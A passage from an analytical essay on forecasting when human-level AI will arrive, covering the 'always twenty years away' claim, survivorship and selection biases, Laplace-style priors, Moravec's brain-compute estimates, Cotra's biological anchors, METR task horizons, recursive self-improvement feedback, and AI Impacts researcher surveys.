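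The mistake doesn't affect the total. Whoever made them, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. But it removes the support for the claim that experts and amateurs predict alike. Armstrong then redid the comparison using groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation, and a slightly wider span:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
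| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The joke describes futurists and people trying to build AGI much better than it describes AI researchers in general. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though he called the data incredibly sparse. The 54% appears to be seven predictions out of thirteen, and the 13% is probably one out of eight.

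*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still repeats the original finding. It describes a persistent tendency of experts to put AGI 15 to 25 years away "regardless of when asked", and attributes the discovery to early expert surveys. But it cites a 2014 paper that used the same collection of predictions, most of which were voluntary public statements rather than answers to survey questions.

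### Does the date recede?

For the joke to be right, the predicted date also has to keep getting later. AI Impacts calculated the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon, the number of years until the predicted date. If all forecasters had predicted 2030, horizons would have shrunk by a year every year, and the correlation would have been −1. If they had kept choosing dates around twenty years ahead, it would have been about zero. The actual correlation was 0.13, close to what the joke implies.

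However, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* warns that most of the predictions came from the final decade or two of the collection, so the correlation is weak evidence about the long run. The six predictions from before 1980 all had horizons below the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had the same habits, the chance of all six falling below the median would be 1.6%, the same as six coin tosses all coming up heads. So early public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, although the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey were not. Predictions from before and after 2000 were very similar.

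The median horizon of thirty years also doesn't fit the joke about twenty. It matches Platt's law, a rival version from the 1980s with a horizon of thirty years. The same collection of forecasts can support both versions because the most common horizon and the median are different measures, and the two analyses used different rules for interpreting a forecast.

*Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (2023) reprints a passage of *Superintelligence* in which Nick Bostrom offers several reasons why a forecaster might settle on twenty years. Twenty years is soon enough to get attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. A technology that will change the world in less than fifteen years probably already exists as a prototype, so a shorter forecast is easier to challenge. Twenty years may also be about what remains of the forecaster's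 career, which limits the embarrassment if the prediction fails. Only the last reason really reflects badly on the forecaster, since someone who sees no prototype but sincerely expects the breakthroughs might also choose twenty years.

Kurzweil's predicted date for a computer passing the Turing test has stayed at 2029, which was 30 years away in 1999 and is about three years away in late 2026. The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away therefore doesn't apply to him. But keeping the same date for 27 years isn't evidence that the date is accurate, and could just as well mean that he has paid too little attention to developments since 1999.

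A field's predicted date for human-level AI can keep moving later even if nobody revises their own prediction, because new people may keep joining with later dates. A collection of predictions by different people is therefore poor evidence that any one of them has postponed theirs. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter suspects that the heads of technology companies update their predictions so that the breakthrough is always equally far off. Testing that would require a series of dated predictions from each of them.

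Even one person can reasonably keep moving the predicted date back. Suppose a researcher believes that every year brings a 3.4% chance of human-level AI, regardless of what has happened before. The chance of success within twenty years is then about even, and if nothing has happened by next January, the chance for the following twenty years is the same. But at 3.4% a year, the chance of going seventy years without success is only about 9%, so anyone who had been making this prediction since 1956 ought to suspect that the rate was too high.

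### Just in time for the forecaster

A less kind theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, every forecaster's dates matched. The journalist Joel Garreau suspected that people did the same with other technologies, and in 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*.

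The evidence for the law is poor. Maes did not keep her data. Kelly made a new collection of predictions of the singularity and found that half of the forecasters expected it before they died, assuming that they lived to 100. This assumption is generous, and expecting the singularity some time before death is a much looser criterion than expecting it just before death. A 30-year-old who expects AI in forty years would meet Kelly's criterion, even though the predicted date is thirty years before the assumed death.

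Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions in the MIRI collection. Only 12 of these (22%) named a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If forecasters ignored their own deaths and their dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after, about 17% would still fall that close. With only 55 predictions, the five-point difference could easily be chance.

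AI Impacts tested the law using the forecasters' ages. If people predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty, so age and expected wait would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The law might still hold for the predictions Maes looked at. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying a mind into a computer would save the forecaster's life fairly directly, but a machine that could only do a person's job would not. Wishful thinking would then distort predictions of mind-copying more than predictions of human-level AI.

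### Whose forecasts get published

Selection is a more convincing source of bias, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early predictions are more likely to be published than late ones. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in a century, and publishers have more reason to print it. Similarly, an author describing the world of 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but has no reason to mention it if they expect it in 2080.

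Some of the bias came from the people who recorded the predictions. In a public bet about the Turing test, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor predicted that none would. The MIRI collection included only Kurzweil's prediction.

Surveys should be less prone to this bias, since the organisers choose whom to ask and respondents don't need a striking opinion to take part. AI Impacts compared seven survey results with public statements by similar kinds of people. The survey median was later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three it fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimates the difference at roughly a decade, or a little less. The categories were rough and the groups tiny, so the size of the bias is a guess, though its direction is as expected.

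Surveys of AI researchers have their own selection problem, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this is especially true of AGI, since hardly anyone would choose to work on it without believing it feasible. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Selection could explain this 18-year gap, but AGI researchers could also know more. If knowledge explains part of the gap, the bias is smaller than 18 years.

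### "They were wrong before"

Many people draw a practical lesson from this history, which is to ignore the current dates. Spelled out, the argument is something like this:

1. Earlier forecasters gave dates for human-level AI, and those dates passed without it.
2. Today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
3. When most forecasts of a certain kind have failed, similar forecasts deserve less confidence.
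4. So human-level AI will probably arrive later than today's forecasters say.

The opening premise is true of some famous predictions, but fewer than people tend to assume. Only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed when Armstrong and Sotala counted. The median date was 2030, so at least half of the dates are still in the future in late 2026.

Failed predictions are also a biased sample, because those with short deadlines fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict AI within ten years, ten within twenty and ten within thirty. By the end of 2010, all thirty of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with twenty of the twenty-year ones and ten of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures were ten-year predictions, though only a third of all the predictions were. Someone who studied only the failures would think that forecasters had expected AI sooner than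 they did.

AI Impacts uses an example of this kind to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who took the resemblance between failed predictions and all predictions as a sign that forecasters had not changed. If forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter timelines than the rest. The resemblance is therefore slight evidence that their habits changed, though 15 failed predictions may be too few to support any conclusion.

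The two sides disagree mostly about premise 2. In its favour, forecasts made before and after 2000 have similar horizons, which is odd if forecasters were responding to evidence, since the evidence grew every year. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, looked for the reasoning behind the dates, found only a little and guessed that most were close to gut reactions. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts' intuitions tend to be good when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict AGI get no such feedback. Grace also mentions the familiar problem of differing definitions. All of this still applies in 2026.

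One reason to doubt that human-level AI is always twenty years away is that forecasters have more evidence now than in 1960. No program then could hold an ordinary conversation or solve an unfamiliar mathematics problem, so forecasters had to guess how hard such tasks would be. Current forecasters can watch machines do many of them and measure how fast the machines improve. They may still misjudge what is left, but that would be a different mistake from assuming that a chess program is close to human intelligence.

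The third premise is sensible, but it doesn't lead to the conclusion, because having less confidence in a forecast doesn't mean expecting a later date. If a friend who is bad at estimating distances says the station is a mile away, it could be two miles away, but it could also be half a mile. Armstrong and Sotala recommended being much more uncertain about every date, which makes both early and late arrivals more plausible.

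Anyone who concludes that AI will come later than forecasters say must also show that the forecasters' errors run in one direction. Early public forecasts do tend to be too early, and selection effects push the same way, by perhaps a decade. But some recent forecasts seem to have been too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a leading forecast from the early 2020s, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra centred her estimate on the 2050s, and judges that date no longer plausible. It reports that most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. These dates reflect a change of opinion rather than the arrival of human-level AI, so they could also be wrong. Still, someone who had added twenty years to every forecast in 2020 would now seem more mistaken than Cotra.

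### How much should seventy years of failure count?

One can also use past failures to estimate the chance of another, without relying on anyone's predictions. The usual starting point is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance seems equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the probability that the next attempt will also fail is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

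Take each year of AI research as one attempt, starting with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, from which people usually date the field. By 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the probability of failing again next year is 71/72. The probability of failing in each of the next twenty years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91,

since every other number cancels. That leaves a probability of 20/91, or 22%, that AGI arrives within twenty years.

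Davidson identified a serious flaw in this calculation in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Those probabilities were unreasonably high for AGI in 1956, and a forecaster who starts with them will still overestimate the chance of success after seventy years of failure.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. He suggests values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how often ambitious but feasible research projects succeed and how rarely a technology transforms work and society. If the first-year chance is 1 in *N*, then in his standard version the chance for the next year, after *n* failures, is 1 in (*N* + *n*). With *N* at 300, it is now 1 in 370. The probability of twenty more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × …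 × 388/389, which comes to 369/389, so the chance of AGI within twenty years is 20/389, or 5%. Other starting points give these results:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within the next twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 2% |

How much past failure matters in each row depends on the starting estimate. It greatly lowers a yearly chance that began at 1 in 2, but lowers one that began at 1 in 300 by only about a fifth. Starting at 1 in 300 amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years, and seventy years without it is hardly surprising on that view. The low figure of 5% therefore comes mostly from the assumption that AGI is hard, and the record of failure since the 1950s is the weaker reason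 for thinking the chance is tiny.

Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* discusses how the rule gives different answers for years and for months, especially when there is little evidence. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. After seventy years of failures, though, the choice of unit makes little difference, as both versions give a 22% chance for the next twenty.

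Other choices change the estimate more. One might start the count in 2000, on the grounds that computers comparable to a human brain were unaffordable before then. Laplace's rule then gives 20/47, or 43%. One might also count effort instead of years, because far more people and computing power go into AI now than in 1956, so each year includes many more attempts. Davidson found that this raised his estimates by a factor of two to four. After weighing several versions, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

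In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's framework, one reader rejects the whole approach, objecting that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that, even if it did, that trial's chance of success would reveal nothing about later trials. Davidson admits that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two gave yearly chances within a factor of two of each other.

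A bigger limitation is that the calculation uses only one fact about AI, that AGI has not arrived. It would give the same answer if machines had learned nothing since 1956 or were a month away from doing everything people can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. With systems like GPT-6 Astra in use, the same omission may now make the figures too low.

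## How forecasters calculate a date

Most calculated dates for human-level AI start from something that has grown exponentially. The forecaster measures its current level, decides what level would be enough, and calculates when it will get there. Forecasters have done this with the computing power a dollar buys, the computation needed to train a machine, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Because AI now does some of the work of AI research, they also have to decide whether the growth will speed up.

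### Matching computers to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap computers would have enough power to match people in the 2020s. To get this date, he had to convert brain tissue into computing power. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
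2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes about a billion (10⁹) instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This comparison is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction and a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

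Forecasters then calculate when such a computer will become affordable. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* puts high-end desktop computers of the late 1990s at 10⁹ instructions a second, so they had to become 100,000 times faster. That takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, and counting from 1998 gives 2023.

Suppose Moravec was badly wrong and the brain needs 10¹⁷ instructions a second. A thousandfold increase is only ten more doublings, so the date moves by just 15 years, to 2038. Moravec's own estimate had once been much lower. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recalls that in the 1970s he put the brain at about 10¹² operations a second. The table shows when an affordable machine would reach each level, starting from 10⁹ in 1998:

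| Instructions a second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2025 | 2038 | 2051 |

The predicted date depends as much on the assumed doubling time as on the estimate of the brain's capacity. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. If the brain's capacity is put at 10¹⁴, using the slowest of these rates instead of the fastest delays the date by 16 years. Raising the brain estimate a thousandfold delays it by about 15 years if capacity doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil also reasoned from the falling price of computation, which may help explain why his date of 2029 is so close to the one Moravec gave in 1988.

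The weakest premise is that software will be ready when the hardware is. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that growth in computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. He had some evidence from robot vision. Programs could follow a white line at a million instructions a second and a road at 100 million. He also thought that early AI researchers had failed because they copied only conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs far more computation.

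In an exchange of comments, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, one shouldn't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. This was a good question because Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for human-level intelligence within a decade. He believed that nobody would waste such an expensive machine on imitating one person, but that can't be the whole explanation, since no laboratory in 2008 had a program that would have reached human level on any computer.

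Exponential growth reduces how much a mistake about the brain changes the predicted date, but it doesn't do the same for a mistake about software. If the missing idea takes thirty years to find, the date moves by thirty years. *Rise of the Robots* may allow for some of this delay, because it predicts that robots with the same 10¹⁴ instructions a second will start to rival human intelligence "by 2050", well after the hardware was due.

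### The cost of training

A modern AI model learns from examples during training, which takes far more computation than using the model afterwards. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train a human-level machine. Her comparisons with nature became known as biological anchors. In outline, the calculation went like this:

1. Choose a natural process that led to human intelligence, such as a childhood or the whole of evolution.
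2. Estimate how much computation the process involved, and treat that as the computation needed for training.
3. Estimate how quickly computing gets cheaper, training methods improve and budgets grow.
4. Find the year when the largest affordable training run is big enough.
5. Repeat this for the other anchors and combine the dates, giving more weight to the more convincing anchors.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of life, about a billion seconds, comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra estimated around 10⁴¹ operations for evolution, counting those performed by our ancestors' nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. Going from the smaller number to the larger takes 56 doublings, so even if affordable computation doubled every year, these two estimates, or anchors, would give dates 56 years apart. The final date therefore depended a lot on how much weight Cotra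 gave to each anchor, including several in between that she based on how neural networks learn.

Cotra's central date in the 2050s now looks too late. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes this mainly to her estimate of how fast training methods improve. He says that she had only one study to work from and rounded its figure down, but that rounding it up would still have given a date much too late.

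A mistake in a growth rate compounds every year. If better methods double a given computer's capability every two and a half years, the gain after ten years is 16-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the gain after ten years is about 59,000-fold.

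One reader in the discussion suspects that the 2050s were a socially acceptable answer and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to keep it. The reader points out that when Cotra later brought her date forward, she made about five changes to the model, and none simply raised the rate at which methods improve. Cotra said that most of the changes came from further thought and conversation, not from events. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have produced an earlier date in 2020, but that doesn't show that Cotra wanted a late one. Alexander became less convinced of the theory as he looked into the inputs.

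Even if forecasters had the right growth rates, their comparison with nature would be doubtful. Evolution was under no pressure to limit the computation it used, so an engineer might need only a tiny fraction of that amount. An estimate based on a childhood could instead be too low, because a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution took a very long time to produce.

### Extending the length of tasks

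A more recent method uses measurements from METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gives each model a set of software and research tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% task horizon.

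These task horizons have grown very quickly. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists the figures for leading models:

| Year | Model | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

METR lists Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it added to its chart in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. A forecaster might ask when a model will have a task horizon of a working month, or about 167 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. How long this takes depends on which part of the past the forecaster extends, using the doubling times that METR (2026) calculated in January:

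| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's rate since 2024 | 89 days | About 10 months |
| A round figure, close to METR's 131 days since 2023 | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| METR's rate since 2019 | 196 days | About 22 months |

Counting from spring 2026 gives a date between early 2027 and early 2028. The starting point matters less, for the same reason that the size of the brain mattered less to Moravec. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. That fourfold range shifts the date by only about six months at the fastest rate.

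So far, the bigger mistake has been to assume that the recent pace would slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who had moved to METR, explains that when she made her latest forecasts, the best model had a task horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, she thought those forecasts were much too conservative. Clark reports that she considered about 100 hours by the end of the year not unreasonable.

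It's hard to tell whether models are on course for that. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, METR has to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models were largely the same.

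A common objection is that a model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough for real work. But if reliability improves at the same pace, requiring a higher success rate only delays the date. Suppose the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. Requiring 80% then adds 2.3 doublings, or just under seven months at the 89-day rate. The objection is stronger for work that demands 99%, because a few dozen long tasks are too few to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 95% one. However, a company can run a model several times and keep the best result if checking the work is much easier than doing it.

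The weakest premise is that a long enough task horizon amounts to human-level AI. METR chose its tasks to cover skills used in software engineering and research, and a program can often score the results. A month of a nurse's or a manager's work differs from these tasks in more than length. At Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that matching people on tasks lasting months or years would be enough for most of what people do, while one reader objects that this makes AGI just today's language model "but... better?". The extrapolation helps estimate when a machine will be able to do a month of programming, but a forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to add a separate guess about everything else.

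### Adding AI that does AI research

All these calculations extend a past rate of growth. If AI speeds up AI research, that rate will change, and in the extreme case the result is the intelligence explosion that Good described.

A small change in the rate has a large effect on distant dates. Suppose task horizons now double every four months. At a constant rate, ten doublings would take 40 months and raise the horizon from 16 hours to about eight working years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the ten would take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, they would take 64. The three assumptions give almost the same figures for the next two or three doublings, so current measurements are a poor way to choose between them.

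Economists therefore try to measure the feedback directly. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. As with Good's machines, this loop can slow down if improvements get harder to find, which has happened with computer chips. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

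*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the balance as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In a simple case where the number is 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large. An initial gain of 10 units leads to further gains of 6, 3.6 and so on, which bring the total to 25. The feedback multiplies the original gain by two and a half, but it dies out without new people or computers. If the number were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

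Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their reasoning, slightly simplified, has three steps:

1. In recent years, algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year, while research effort has also tripled every year.
2. To keep up this pace without more people or computers, AI would have to triple the effective research effort each time algorithms became three times as efficient.
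3. A tripling in efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas the threshold of 15% a point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

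But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If, for example, productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been growing. In a note about the paper published in July (METR 2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

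Naam, a futurist and novelist, was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to become less than twice as strong. The choice of survey could explain much of this difference. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, reported that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the same calculation used those figures, the loop would have to become about three and a half to seven times stronger. This comparison is rough because the workers were not all AI researchers.

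The AI companies have published other figures that suggest a growing effect:

- *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. Both figures come from the company's own account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
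- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
- A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean making eight times as much progress, and OpenAI's figures show only what it spends on AI assistance. Still, a company is unlikely to let its researchers spend $600 a day on something it thinks is useless. The result on research decisions is more relevant to the loop, because choosing experiments is a part of research that people might otherwise have to keep doing.

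Analysts also disagree about whether progress has already sped up. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. Naam saw no sign of one in September. METR then published a report on Anthropic that found an acceleration starting in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's report uses Anthropic's internal index of ability and unpublished data, so outsiders can't fully check it.

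Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged that AI progress at the company may now be twice as fast as in 2024–25. He thinks this largely meets the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a doubling wouldn't necessarily mean that the loop can sustain itself, since in the simple example above, a reproduction number of 0.5 would be enough to double the eventual gain from each improvement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. He thinks they were right to shorten them, but asks why they hadn't already accounted for what the companies were saying.

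A shortage of something other than intelligence could weaken the loop, however strong it is today. The Korea Times gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the cost and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80%. In AI research, the shortage could be of chips or of time for experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time each pass around the loop takes is a neglected part of the calculation. It also finds runaway growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

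More money could relieve some of these shortages. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. This loop is slower because data centres and power stations take time to build.

AI may also speed up only part of its own development. Suppose half the computation in training is for a process that AI can improve, and half is for one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the computation needed for the first process, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, and they think AI will probably accelerate first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A forecaster using METR's software tasks could then see explosive progress on the chart while most other work advanced much more slowly.

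## What researchers, forecasting panels and company heads expect

Most published dates for human-level AI are people's judgements, not calculations that others can check. Dates published in 2026 ran from 2028 to 2098. Different definitions explain some of this range, but different people's answers to the same question can also be decades apart, as can answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing.

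### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best record of how expert opinion has changed is a series by AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers almost identical questions four times since 2016. AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading conferences or in one leading journal. Portfolio lists the years by which the respondents collectively gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round:

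| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

In 2016, researchers expected human-level AI in 2061, which was 45 years away. By 2024, they expected it in 18 years. The wait had shrunk by 27 years, whereas it would have shrunk by only eight if they had kept to 2061. The latest forecast happens to be close to the figure in the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, but the joke implies a constant wait, and this one has shortened.

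Nearly all of the change came after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve in the next year. A later recalculation put the 2022 date at 2060, which makes the second change thirteen years. In 2023, AI Impacts also started inviting authors from six publications instead of two, which could have changed the result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on that survey, found that the wider pool made no notable difference.

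AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The answers therefore predate GPT-5, and the same people might well give earlier dates now.

### Where a date like 2047 comes from

No researcher had to name 2047. AI Impacts calculated it from the answers in three steps:

1. Each respondent gave three points. Half of them named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.
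2. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points.
3. It averaged all the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Taken alone, the answers from the half of respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, 17 years away. The answers from the half who estimated chances put it at 2057, 34 years away. The two halves should have agreed, since they were describing the same beliefs in different ways. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

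*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023, which show the effect just as clearly before any curve-fitting. The median answer was 20 years away when respondents were asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, but 30% when they were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years.

Individuals also disagreed a lot. The middle 70% of respondents put the 50% chance anywhere from 7 to 50 years away. A single headline date hides this range, and Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the probability curve, such as the years with a 20% and an 80% chance.

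### Every task, but not every job

The strangest result is the 69-year gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about whole occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 those dates were 2047 and 2116 respectively.

This makes little sense if we take the definitions literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and explaining the risks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see why automating the whole job would take another 69 years. In both questions, respondents were also told to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore cases like jury service, where being human matters in itself.

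Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which exceeded sixty years in each of the first three surveys, but they suggest several possibilities:

- The HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question didn't.
- Before answering about FAOL, people had to consider four particular jobs and then think of one that would be among the last to go. Having a stubborn example in mind may have made full automation seem further away.
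- "Occupation" may have made people think of physical work in a way that "task" didn't.
- Some people may have answered about adoption in spite of the instructions.

The last explanation is quite plausible, because professional readers make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to disregard deployment.

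The gap doesn't necessarily mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts sends most of its questions to random subsets of respondents. 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. But random groups of this size should have similar opinions, so the wording or order of the questions must have caused most of the gap.

Asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, people most often named one in computing and mathematics, ahead of science and healthcare. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a British careers charity, reports that the median respondent saw only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. People may see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's. Still, these answers seem at odds with the evidence that programming and AI research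 are among the areas where AI has advanced fastest.

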